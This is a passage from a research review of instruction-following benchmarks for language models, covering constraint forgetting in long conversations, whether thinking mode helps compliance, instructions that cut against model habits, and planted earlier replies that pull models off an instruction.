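| One, from the first turn | 26% | over 11% |
| Three, all from the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, then two more at intervals of 5 or 10 turns | 63% | 40% |
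| A random mix of additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

The 63% overstates the effect of length, since those conversations begin with one constraint and end with three. But even after the third constraint was added, models did worse than in conversations that had all three from the start. Constraints seem harder to follow together when they are given one at a time. Coding may be an exception, because *SWE-IF* (2025) reports that models followed instructions better when they received them over several rounds of editing than all at once. There, each new instruction prompts a revision of existing code.

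In a further set of conversations, a new constraint replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level at each replacement and then fell again, often faster than before. So models follow a constraint less reliably as more turns pass after the user states it, but a long conversation doesn't by itself stop them from following a new one.

The judge wrongly failed about 12% of compliant answers in a trial on single-turn replies, so a perfect answer to three constraints would pass only about 69% of the time if such errors were independent. This lowers every score, but it would not cause a decline unless the judge made the error more often later in the conversation. The team also dropped the oldest turns whenever a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, so the constraint a model broke may sometimes have been missing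 from its input. In the random mix, though, every constraint in force was at most 15 turns old, and accuracy still fell.

### EvolIF: until the user gives up

EvolIF, introduced in *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025), has no fixed conversation length. It simulates a user who starts with three patience points and loses one each time a reply breaks any constraint. A fully compliant reply restores all three. The conversation ends when the model fails three times in a row. During the conversation, the user changes topics, returns to old ones, and adds, alters or drops constraints.

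GPT-5 lasted longest of the ten models, averaging 19.3 turns, 14.1 of them fully successful. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 16.4 turns and Mistral Large 3 averaged 7.9.

GPT-5 met every constraint on 72.9% of its turns. If each turn were an independent draw with a failure rate f of 27.1%, the expected wait for three failures in a row would be

(1 − f³) / ((1 − f) × f³) ≈ 68 turns.

GPT-5's conversations ended after 19 turns, so its failures must come in runs. Its recovery score also suggests this, since it succeeded only 29% of the time on the turn after a failure. The stopping rule makes this score somewhat too low, because every conversation has to end with three failures in a row, and no recovery can follow the last of them.

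The runs of failures may have little to do with memory. If the model cannot meet one of the user's current constraints, such as a tight character count, it will fail on every turn until the user changes that constraint. EvolIF measures how long a model can keep following instructions as they change, but it can't distinguish failures caused by forgetting a constraint from failures caused by the constraint's difficulty.

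### MultiChallenge: conversations chosen for failure

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), from the company Scale AI, has 273 conversations of at most ten turns, and graders score only the last reply. The conversations fall into four kinds. The 69 that test instruction retention open with a standing rule, such as never to recommend films with a UK rating of 15 or 18, and end with a request that could easily lead a model to break it. The other three kinds test whether a model uses facts the user mentioned earlier, edits the right version of a document, and sticks to its own correct statements.

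The team kept a conversation only if at least three of six leading models failed it. On these conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 41.4% overall and 58.6% on instruction retention, while GPT-4o scored 14.3% on retention. These results show that models do break standing rules within ten turns, but they are a poor measure of how often that happens in ordinary use, because the team discarded the conversations that most of the models handled well. Scores showed no visible trend with the number of turns.

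Newer models do much better. By autumn 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol had reached 82.0% on Scale Labs' leaderboard. This figure isn't strictly comparable with those of 2025, because the benchmark has a new judge and 54 revised tasks, as Gupta and Siegel (2026) describe in *MultiChallenge Update*. They also report that instruction retention is one of the two skills that have improved most, while editing earlier versions remains the hardest.

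### Why the tests disagree about forgetting

| Test | Turns | Who wrote the earlier replies | Conversations the designers kept | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexIF | 4 to 10 | A strong model | Those a strong model solved within eight tries | None detectable |
| MultiChallenge | Up to 10 | One of six models, with human editing | Those at least three of six models failed | None visible |
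| SEQUOR | 50 | The tested model | No filter on whole conversations | 26% fall with one constraint |
| EvolIF | Until three failures in a row | The tested model | Those with at least two constraints on average | Half of the best models' conversations over by about turn 15 |

*ComplexIF* suggests that its result may differ from SEQUOR's because SEQUOR's conversations are much longer, at 50 turns rather than ten. Length explains at most part of the difference, because when SEQUOR's simulated user replaced a constraint every ten turns, accuracy had already dropped before each replacement. The decline therefore starts within the range that ComplexIF covers.

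Who wrote the earlier replies seems to matter more. The two tests that supply a ready-made conversation find no effect of length, while the two in which the model continues from its own replies find a decline. In the poem task, the strong model's earlier poems follow the user's rules, so the tested model sees examples of compliance just before it writes. In SEQUOR, a reply that breaks the constraint stays in the conversation, and the model may copy the mistake. *TurnWise* (2026), which compares models' abilities in single messages and in conversations, reports that scores shift when a weaker model writes the earlier replies, though rankings mostly hold. In a related result, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that performance fell by 39% on average when they revealed a task piece by piece, mostly because models that went wrong did not recover.

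ComplexIF discarded a conversation if a strong model lost track of a constraint in all eight tries, so the test may have removed some of the forgetting it was meant to measure. MultiChallenge, by contrast, kept conversations because models had failed them.

The content of the added turns also matters. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) compares conversations of equal length and attributes the loss of accuracy mainly to changes in what the user wants, and little of it to the number of turns. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) finds that spreading a task over several turns lowered accuracy by 36.3 points, and that clarifying messages that changed nothing lowered it by another 4.4. Both studies concern the request rather than constraints on form, so they bear on the disagreement only indirectly.

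The most direct evidence on whether models forget instructions comes from repeating them. *MMMT-IF* (2024) scatters instructions through a long chat about images. People followed 94% of them when they wrote reference answers. Three leading models of 2024 followed 81% at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth, and *MMMT-IF* reports that their scores rose by 22.3 points on average when all the instructions were repeated at the end. Repeating a constraint cannot make it easier to meet, so a gain of that size means that those models had trouble finding the instructions or giving them enough weight. Repeating every constraint in the last message of ComplexIF's conversations would provide the same check. If scores did not change, that would support ComplexIF's claim that models keep track of constraints over ten turns.

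## Thinking mode on and off: whether reasoning helps compliance

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers usually score only the answer. On the nurse's prompt, a model could use its reasoning to list the three constraints, draft the leaflet and count the words. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether reasoning first makes a model more likely to follow instructions.

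There are two ways to get a model to reason before answering. A user can ask for it in the prompt, typically with "think step by step", which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. A developer can also train the model to reason by default and provide a thinking mode that users switch on or off.

### Asking models to reason step by step

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran models of many sizes on IFEval and ComplexBench, with and without a prompt to reason before answering. By their count, 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval when they reasoned, and every model did worse on ComplexBench. The scores below are constraint-level pass rates, with loose scoring on IFEval.

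| Model | IFEval, direct answer | IFEval, after reasoning | ComplexBench, direct answer | ComplexBench, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% |

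The losses on IFEval range from 16 points for Llama 3 8B to almost nothing for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The team read the cases in which reasoning changed the result. Reasoning helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model planned the content carefully but then missed a simple rule, such as writing in lower case, or when it added something meant to be helpful, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

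### Constraint attention

Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning pulls a model's attention away from the constraints. Attention is the mechanism through which a language model uses earlier text. Whenever it computes the next token, each of its layers gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The team had GPT-4o mark the words in each prompt that state a constraint, and then measured constraint attention in three steps:

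1. For each token of the answer, average the weight that a layer gives to the marked words.
2. Average the results over the whole answer, leaving out the reasoning.
3. Subtract the figure for the answer that followed reasoning from the figure for the direct answer.

In most cases, the constraints got less weight after reasoning. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the model studied most closely, the drop was larger when reasoning turned a success into a failure than when it turned a failure into a success.

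Part of the drop in attention is probably arithmetic. If a model spread its attention evenly over a 100-token prompt, each token would get 1%. If its attention were still spread evenly after 900 tokens of reasoning, each would get 0.1%. The reasoning may also restate the constraints, and the measure doesn't count attention to those restatements. Dilution doesn't easily explain why the drop was larger when the model failed to comply, because the team found no meaningful link between the length of the reasoning and compliance. But a correlation in one small model is weak evidence that lost attention causes the failures.

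In the maths failures analysed in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026), however, models that answered directly tended to make reasoning errors, while models that reasoned step by step often solved the problem but missed an output requirement, such as the units. The paper also compares seven models' attention to constraints in successful and failed answers, and suggests that too much attention to constraints may interfere with reasoning.

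### Remedies

One remedy is to let a model reason only when reasoning helps. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model to predict this from the prompt. With the classifier, Llama 3 8B scored 69.7% on IFEval, compared with 59.0% when it always reasoned and 75.2% when it never did. The classifier beat never reasoning for only three of the 13 models with published IFEval scores, though this comparison is rough because the team tested the classifier on only half of the prompts. They also let the models decide when to reason, but the models often chose to reason when it didn't help.

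Self-reflection did better on IFEval. The model rereads its reasoning and answer, and revises the answer if it finds a fault. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.1% this way, up from 90.6% when answering directly, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 74.3%, up from 63.6%. But self-reflection takes a second pass, and it lowered the ComplexBench scores of ten of the 14 models. Adding corrected examples to the prompt was the least reliable remedy, and cut Llama 3 8B's score to 36.8%.

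*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a method that writes guidance directly into a model's reasoning. With this method, three Qwen models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gained 4.8 to 6.5 points on IFEval.

### The same weights with thinking on and off

A prompt that asks for reasoning adds another instruction to follow, and most of the models whose scores dropped sharply had no special training in reasoning. Li and colleagues also compared models with built-in reasoning against their counterparts without it, and found much smaller losses. On IFEval, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.4 points lower with thinking mode on, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 points below DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1 also had further training, so its comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

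Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, removed that problem by switching thinking on and off in the same model, with the same prompts. Most of the work used the Qwen3 family. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), its developers trained one set of weights to answer both with and without thinking, and a user can turn thinking off by supplying an empty reasoning block. Senthil Kumar deleted the reasoning before scoring. The table gives strict prompt-level pass rates on IFEval, and its last column is the share of prompts that passed in one mode and failed in the other.

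| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change in points | Prompts that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | −3.5 | 20.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.0% | 70.6% | −2.4 | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.1% | 73.8% | −1.3 | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | −0.6 | 10.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | −2.2 | 11.5% |
| Hunyuan 1.8B | 48.1% | 49.7% | +1.7 | 24.4% |
| Hunyuan 4B | 61.4% | 64.7% | +3.3 | 21.6% |
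| Hunyuan 7B | 63.4% | 63.4% | 0.0 | 23.5% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 71.0% | 72.5% | +1.5 | 18.9% |

Turning thinking on slightly lowered compliance in every Qwen3 model but raised it in three of the four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family. Each net change is small compared with the number of prompts whose result flipped between modes. Of the 541 prompts, Qwen3 32B passed about 25 only with thinking on and about 37 only with thinking off. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

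The flips also don't prove that reasoning changed anything on those prompts. Dong and colleagues found that even raising a word limit from 600 to 610 can turn passes into failures. Senthil Kumar repeated the Qwen3 runs with other random seeds, but always used greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable token at every step, so a new seed changes very little. A fairer baseline would be the share of prompts that flip between two randomly sampled runs in the same mode.

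The Qwen3 training recipe may explain part of that family's loss. Qwen3's developers wrote non-thinking examples for a wide range of tasks, including instruction following, but drew the thinking examples from the maths, coding, logic and science questions of an earlier training stage. A later stage of reinforcement learning also rewarded instruction following, so the choice of examples can't be the whole explanation.

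### Planning constraints and precision constraints

The clearest pattern in the same study is that the effect of thinking varies by type of constraint. Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 types by how thinking affected Qwen3's compliance with them. The precision group contains the nine types where compliance got consistently worse. The planning group contains five types where compliance mostly improved and the model has to keep track of the whole answer. The remaining eleven are neutral.

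| Group | Examples | Qwen3, all answers | Qwen3, answers of similar length | Hunyuan models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Total words; letter counts; enough placeholders | +5.3 | +3.6 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Precision | No commas; all capitals; an exact closing phrase | −8.5 | −1.8 | −5.3 to −9.6 |
| Neutral | Required keywords; a title; number of bullet points | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

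The figures are changes in points when thinking is on. Only the Hunyuan column tests whether the groups are real, because Senthil Kumar had already drawn them from the Qwen3 results. All four Hunyuan models gained on planning constraints and lost on precision constraints. For the clinic, this suggests that thinking would help the assistant keep a leaflet under 200 words but might make it less reliable at ending with the exact phone number.

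Answer length accounts for much of the precision loss. If each sentence has a 1% chance of containing a stray comma, an answer of ten sentences breaks a ban on commas about 10% of the time, and one of thirty sentences breaks it 26% of the time. When Senthil Kumar kept only the pairs of answers whose lengths were within 20% of each other, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to 1.8. It was 2.3 points with stricter matching and 1.6 with looser matching. The 20% threshold discards more than half of the pairs, including all those in which thinking changed the length most, so this check can't show how large the loss would be if every answer had kept its length.

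The typical answer hardly changed in length. For Qwen3 32B, the median fell from 179 words to 172, but the mean rose by 21 words. A minority of answers must therefore have grown much longer, perhaps partly because of greedy decoding. *ComplexIF* reports that Qwen3.5 9B, with thinking on and greedy decoding, repeated itself and returned no answer on 72.9% of the program-checked tasks. With the developer's recommended settings, the share that reached the length limit fell to 2.1%. Qwen3 evidently looped far less often on IFEval. Still, its developers report a strict score of 85.0% for Qwen3 32B with thinking on, 11 points above Senthil Kumar's figure. Whatever the cause, this gap between the two test set-ups is about five times as large as the effect of turning thinking on.

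The study also casts doubt on inattention as a general explanation. Senthil Kumar used a small search model to score how closely each reasoning text dealt with the constraint. For planning constraints, the score had almost no correlation with compliance (0.02). The average score was highest in the 39 cases where thinking had turned a success into a failure, so the models had apparently considered the rule and broken it anyway. Copying internal signals from passing runs into failing ones fixed precision failures more often than planning failures, which suggests that the planning gains depend more on the written reasoning.

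### Larger gains on harder constraints

On ComplexIF's program-checked tasks, more reasoning improved the results of every model tested at more than one reasoning setting. Thinking mode raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% and that of the 9B version from 16.0% to 28.0%. Both gains exceed the roughly seven points that separate the 4B and 27B versions without thinking. GPT-OSS 120B, which can't switch reasoning off, scored 12.7% at low effort, 16.5% at medium and 23.1% at high. Thinking mode also lengthened Qwen3.5's responses from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100.

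Leading models also gained from reasoning on AdvancedIF, where a judge grades responses against human-written checklists. He et al. ran four models with minimal and full reasoning. The table gives each model's change in points from minimal to full reasoning.

| Model | Single message | Earlier conversation | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +11.3 | +6.4 | +4.6 | +7.5 |
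| Claude 4 Sonnet | +9.0 | +6.9 | +0.9 | +5.6 |
| GPT-5 | +5.6 | +1.9 | −0.3 | +2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.2 | −1.0 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

Reasoning helps most on single messages, which each contain at least six instructions. For rules in a system prompt, only Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more than one point. The gains shrank between Gemini generations because the newer model does almost as well with minimal reasoning as with full reasoning.

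Two smaller comparisons add exceptions. On 57 IFEval-style prompts in the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 forgot instructions slightly more often than their non-thinking counterparts, but other reasoning models did not necessarily show the same trend. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions that go against a model's habits. The thinking version of Qwen3 235B scored 54.2% in English and the non-thinking version 40.3%. But when a question contained a hidden fault, such as a multiple-choice question with no correct option, the thinking version handled it properly only 5.9% of the time, compared with 34.8% for the non-thinking version. Qwen's developers trained the two versions separately, so they differ in more than reasoning.

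### How one habit can lower one score and raise another

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies varied different things. The largest losses come from prompting older models to reason. Built-in thinking lowers IFEval scores by a few points at most, and it improves results on AdvancedIF and ComplexIF.

The mix of constraints may also matter. Four groups of IFEval's constraints (start and end, punctuation, combination, and language) fall entirely into the precision class, and they account for 229 of IFEval's 834 constraints. ComplexIF uses IFBench's constraints, many of which involve counts, ratios or word positions and look more like planning. *ComplexIF* does not break down the gains from reasoning by constraint type, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

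Difficulty alone could produce much of the contrast. Without thinking, Qwen3 32B fails 23.8% of IFEval's prompts, and thinking rescues about 19% of those failures. It also breaks about 9% of the prompts that the model would have passed. Suppose the same two rates applied to Qwen3.5 27B on ComplexIF, where it passes only 22.3% of tasks without thinking:

- rescued: 77.7% × 0.19 ≈ 15 points
- broken: 22.3% × 0.09 ≈ 2 points
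- net change: about +13 points

The observed change is +15.3. The same behaviour can therefore lower the score by two points on an easy test, where most answers are already right, and raise it by 13 on a hard one.

This shows only that the two results are compatible. The rates may change when the constraints get harder, and Qwen3 1.7B lost more than the larger Qwen3 models even though it had more failures to correct. A direct test would run one current model on IFEval and ComplexIF, several times in each mode, with its recommended settings, and report the results by constraint type.

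### Whether the reasoning itself obeys

All of these tests discard the reasoning and score only the answer. But a user may give instructions about the reasoning itself, for example to keep it short because every token costs money, or to write it in a language she can read. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six such instructions on 300 maths, science and common-sense questions: use a particular language, stay within a word limit, end with a disclaimer, use JSON format, write only in capitals, and use no commas. It covered six open models because the leading closed ones did not reveal their reasoning.

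The team also asked the same models to show their working in the visible answer and applied the same rules there. On average, the models followed the rules 57.3% of the time in their visible working and 15.6% of the time in their reasoning. Qwen3 235B, which followed the rules best in its visible working, scored 78.7% there and 25.0% in its reasoning. No model reasoned in JSON or in capitals when told to. The language rule was the easiest to follow, and DeepSeek-R1 followed it every time. But when the team told DeepSeek-R1 to reason in fewer than five words about 10 + 5, it exceeded the limit by discussing the limit before it answered 15.

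The models evidently understand the rules, since they follow the same ones much better in the visible text. Kwon and colleagues point to training as a possible cause of the gap, because reinforcement learning on maths and code rewards a model for its final answer and gives little weight to how it got there. Telling a model that its reasoning had broken the rule and letting it try again raised compliance by 16.6 points on average, but no model reached 45%. Part of that gain is automatic, because the team kept every first attempt that passed and because models tend to reason more briefly the second time, which helps them meet a word limit.

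The team also trained GPT-OSS 20B on 238 examples of compliant reasoning. Its compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. With further training, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

### Telling a model not to reason

The simplest instruction about reasoning is to skip it and give only the answer. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. A judge looked for any step of inference, such as a calculation, in the text before the answer. Its verdicts agreed with those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time.

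With thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned in its visible text on 99.9% of open-ended questions. On these questions, turning thinking off only moves the reasoning into the answer, where it counts against any limit on length or format. Models reasoned least on yes-or-no questions and most on open-ended ones. Rewriting a question to include possible answers made it much easier for them to reply with the answer alone.

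Across the five models that can turn thinking off completely, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of open-ended responses with nothing but the answer from almost zero to about 40%. Accuracy fell by about 15 points. A user who insists on a bare answer to a hard question is therefore more likely to get a wrong one, and scoring only compliance with the constraint would make this change look like an improvement.

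## Inverse IFEval: instructions that go against a model's habits

If the nurse tells her assistant to spell every word correctly, it will almost certainly do so, but it would have done so anyway. A correctly spelled leaflet is therefore no evidence that the assistant follows instructions. To find out whether a model is following an instruction or just its habits, a tester needs to ask for something the model would not otherwise do.

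One way to test instructions that go against a model's habits is to keep the question the same and change what the prompt asks for. In an early version, *Beyond Instruction Following* (2024) gave models questions with rules that lead to the right answers, then replaced each rule's conclusion with a random wrong one. Scores fell in most cases, so the models had sometimes been relying on their own knowledge of the answers rather than following the rules.

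### Counting only the questions a model can answer

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave five Qwen3.5 models the same inputs under a standard and a reversed instruction. The reversed instruction was to give an incorrect option for a multiple-choice question, the opposite of the true sentiment for a film review, or twice the answer for a sum.

A model that gives the ordinary correct answer under the reversed instruction has ignored it. A model that gives some other answer may have obeyed, or it may simply not know the correct one. Farajidizaji and Raina therefore count only the questions that the model gets right under the standard instruction:

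failure rate = questions answered correctly under both instructions / questions answered correctly under the standard instruction

If a model answers 60 questions correctly when asked for the right answer, and still answers 45 of them correctly when asked for a wrong one, its failure rate is 75%.

| Model size (parameters) | Reading questions, accuracy | Reading questions, failure rate | Film reviews, accuracy | Film reviews, failure rate |
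|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.2% | 95.7% | 82.5% | 93.6% |
| 2 billion | 81.1% | 98.0% | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| 4 billion | 90.6% | 80.7% | 89.1% | 36.8% |
| 9 billion | 92.8% | 25.1% | 90.4% | 49.9% |
| 27 billion | 95.0% | 4.2% | 92.0% | 8.6% |

The smallest model does reasonably well on the reading questions, but it almost never gives a wrong answer when asked to. Lack of skill can't explain this, because a model that guessed blindly among the four options would pick the right answer, and so fail, only about 25% of the time. The model must have a strong tendency to answer correctly.

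Larger models sometimes fail more often than smaller ones. On one set of arithmetic problems, the failure rate rose from 5.2% for the 9-billion-parameter model to 17.7% for the largest. The wording of the instruction also affects the failure rate, especially for mid-sized models. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57% over three wordings of the reversed instruction, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so it mostly followed some wordings and mostly failed on others.

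### Eight habits turned around

*Inverse IFEval*, which a team led by ByteDance researchers published in September 2025, applies the same idea to a wider range of habits. The team had worked with the people who write training answers for language models, and noticed that these answers follow fixed conventions, in that they are correct, tidy and well formatted. The team reversed these conventions to get eight types of question, with half the questions in English and half in Chinese.

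| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code without comments | 198 | Write a database command with no comments and no text around it |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 186 | Answer ten easy questions, but get only five right |
| Instructional induction | 154 | Two friends run the length of a 400-metre path at different speeds; how far did each run? |
| Mid-turn modification | 108 | A long message withdraws several questions about gemstones, then asks how many sides a triangle has |
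| Counterfactual answering | 108 | Use only a passage that names H.G. Wells as the author of *The Hound of the Baskervilles* |
| Question correction | 90 | A multiple-choice sum whose answer is 1,520, with options from 1,516 to 1,519 |
| Intentional textual flaws | 86 | Write three sentences with one, two and three typos |
| Unconventional formatting | 82 | Give ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs |

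Experts wrote sample questions for each type, and language models produced many more in the same style. Programs then removed near-duplicates, and experts checked the rest and wrote scoring criteria for each question. The team compares such requests to the puzzles in an IQ test, which measure something general although nobody meets them in daily life. It doesn't claim that the requests are useful in themselves.

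An LLM judge grades the answers, but judges have habits too. When Zeng and colleagues gave judges instructions containing a negation, the judges often overlooked it in their reasoning and praised the conventionally helpful answer. The first judge for Inverse IFEval agreed with human experts on 88% of answers. The team raised this to 98% by choosing a separate judge model and prompt for each instruction type. In five of the eight types, the judge sees only the scoring criteria and the answer, so the question can't mislead it. The 98% may be slightly too high if the team picked each combination using the same answers it used to measure accuracy.

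### What the models of 2025 scored

The first two columns of scores cover all eight types, and the last three cover single types in English.

| Model | English | Chinese | Question correction | Deliberately incorrect | Textual flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | 75.7% | 76.5% | 56.7% | 78.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 73.7% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 75.3% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.6% | 74.5% | 53.3% | 86.0% | 78.3% |
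| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 67.2% | 73.8% | 29.6% | 90.3% | 83.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 60.0% | 65.9% | 32.6% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 47.5% | 51.9% | 30.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, non-thinking | 30.4% | 31.4% | 27.0% | 14.3% | 14.0% |

GPT-OSS 120B was the best model at spotting faulty questions but among the worse ones at giving wrong answers on purpose, while Claude 4 Opus was the reverse. So resisting habit is not a single skill. The types also test different things. In question correction, a model passes by declining to pick an option, even though the question literally asks for one. The running problem tests whether the model reads carefully. Only some types, such as deliberately incorrect answers, set a clear instruction against a habit.

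One prompt states that a car weighs 1,500 kilograms, lists several other quantities such as air density and acceleration, and asks for the car's weight. Claude 4 Opus calculated 91 kilograms. In a question-correction task about a cup of water, it worked out the correct weight of 75 grams, noticed that this was not an option, and chose 45 grams as "a reasonable middle value". Doubao 1.6, a ByteDance model, answered all five questions correctly when the prompt allowed it only one correct answer.

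Two of the published columns seem to have their labels swapped. The English half has 99 questions on code without comments and 41 on formatting, but the overall scores add up only if these counts are reversed. If the labels are swapped, o3 scored 68.4% on code without comments and 82.9% on formatting, and the code type is one of the harder ones for most models.

The team also let five models answer each question 32 times and kept the best answer, and four scored close to 90 or above. The team concludes that the tasks are within the models' abilities and that training could raise scores a lot. But a model with only a 7% chance of passing each question on a single try would also score about 90% with 32 tries (1 − 0.93³² ≈ 0.90). The result shows that habit rarely blocks the right behaviour completely, but it gives little indication of how close a model is to doing it reliably.

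Models rank differently on Inverse IFEval than on IFEval. Among the 13 models compared, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and second on both tests, but Qwen3 235B without thinking fell from fifth on IFEval to 13th. GPT-OSS 120B fell from fourth to ninth, and Doubao 1.6 rose from 12th to sixth. All three non-thinking models lost places, so the changes partly reflect the benefit of reasoning on hard constraints, which appears on other tests too. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences in scores.

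### Playing a student who is bad at maths

Some users have a practical reason to want a model that performs badly. Pupils can learn by explaining maths to a weaker classmate, so a model simulating that classmate has to make mistakes. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) had seven models answer 100 grade-school word problems as a strong or a weak middle school student. The prompt for the weak student describes careless arithmetic, second-guessing, counting on fingers and frustration, and asks for realistic mistakes. The team wrote detailed prompts because one-sentence descriptions had produced identical answers for both students.

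The table gives the share of correct final answers, averaged over three runs. In the last column, the model reread its answer as the weak student and revised it to fit the description better.

| Model | No role | Strong student | Weak student | Weak student, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 78.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 97.7% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 97.0% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
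| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 94.0% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Only the weak-student scores help show whether models follow the role instruction, because the strong-student scores stay within three points of the scores without a role. As the weak student, four of the seven models lost between 12 and 29 points, although the paper's introduction gives the drop as under 5 points for most models. Adding a second trait weakened the effect. When the prompt also gave the student's race, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as the weak student rose from 74% to between 88% and 90%.

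OpenAI's o1 did change its reasoning, although it seems to have ignored the instruction. GPT-4o rated how clearly each model's two students differed, from 1 (no contrast) to 3 (strong contrast), and o1 averaged 2.7, the same as Llama 3.1 70B. As the weak student, o1 often made a mistake and then corrected it, perhaps because its training rewards checking its own work. Whether o1 disobeyed is debatable, because the prompt asked for mistakes, not a wrong final answer. The test has no correct score for a weak student, so it can show which models change their behaviour most, but not how often each one complies.

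### When earlier replies contradict the instruction

A habit can also form within a single conversation. The tests of long conversations suggested that models may copy their own earlier mistakes. Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested this directly in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* by writing the model's earlier replies themselves.

In one set-up, the user's first message tells the model to answer every question with "USA". The conversation continues with factual questions, each followed by a reply of "EU" that the researchers wrote in the assistant's name. The user then asks a new question, and the model writes its own answer. "USA" follows the instruction, and "EU" follows the pattern of the planted replies. The researchers tested twelve different numbers of planted replies, from 1 to 50, with 35 trials at each.

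Five of the instructions ask for a fixed output like this one. Eight others set a task, such as translating each question into Russian when the planted replies are in French, or writing code in JavaScript when the planted replies use Python. The table shows the share of trials in which the model followed the instruction, averaged over all lengths. The switch point is the smallest number of planted replies at which that share fell to 50% or less.

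| Model | Fixed output | Switch point | Task | Switch point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | none up to 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Average of 13 models | 27% | – | 43% | – |

With fixed outputs, nine of the 13 models had switched by the third planted reply. Scores on IFBench and on a test of graduate-level science did not predict which models would hold out. On tasks, IFBench scores correlated moderately with resistance (0.55), at the edge of statistical significance. In the open model OLMo 3.1 32B, training on human-style preferences raised compliance on tasks from 4% to 22%, and further training with verifier rewards left it at 22%.

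Whether models follow an instruction also depends on its content. On average, models followed the instruction to say "I love being helpful" in 32% of trials and "I hate being helpful" in 18%. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of fixed-output instructions that agreed with its training, such as stating that the earth is round, and 6% of those that went against it. Testing only the first kind would have made the model seem very resistant to patterns, when much of that resistance came from what it was already inclined to say.

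### Why tasks resist the pattern better

All the models except the two Llama models, 11 of 13, followed task instructions more often than fixed-output ones. Tasks differ from fixed outputs in that the model has to deal with each question and its replies vary. Camassa and Shiller tested these differences separately with extra conditions on three models. In one, the model classifies each question as science or humanities, so it has to read the question but replies with a single word. In the other, it ignores the question and writes one to three sentences about animals, or about geography.

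| Condition | Reads the question | Varied replies | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "USA" | no | no | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify the question | yes | no | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Facts about animals | no | yes | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Facts about geography | no | yes | 42% | 79% | 51% |

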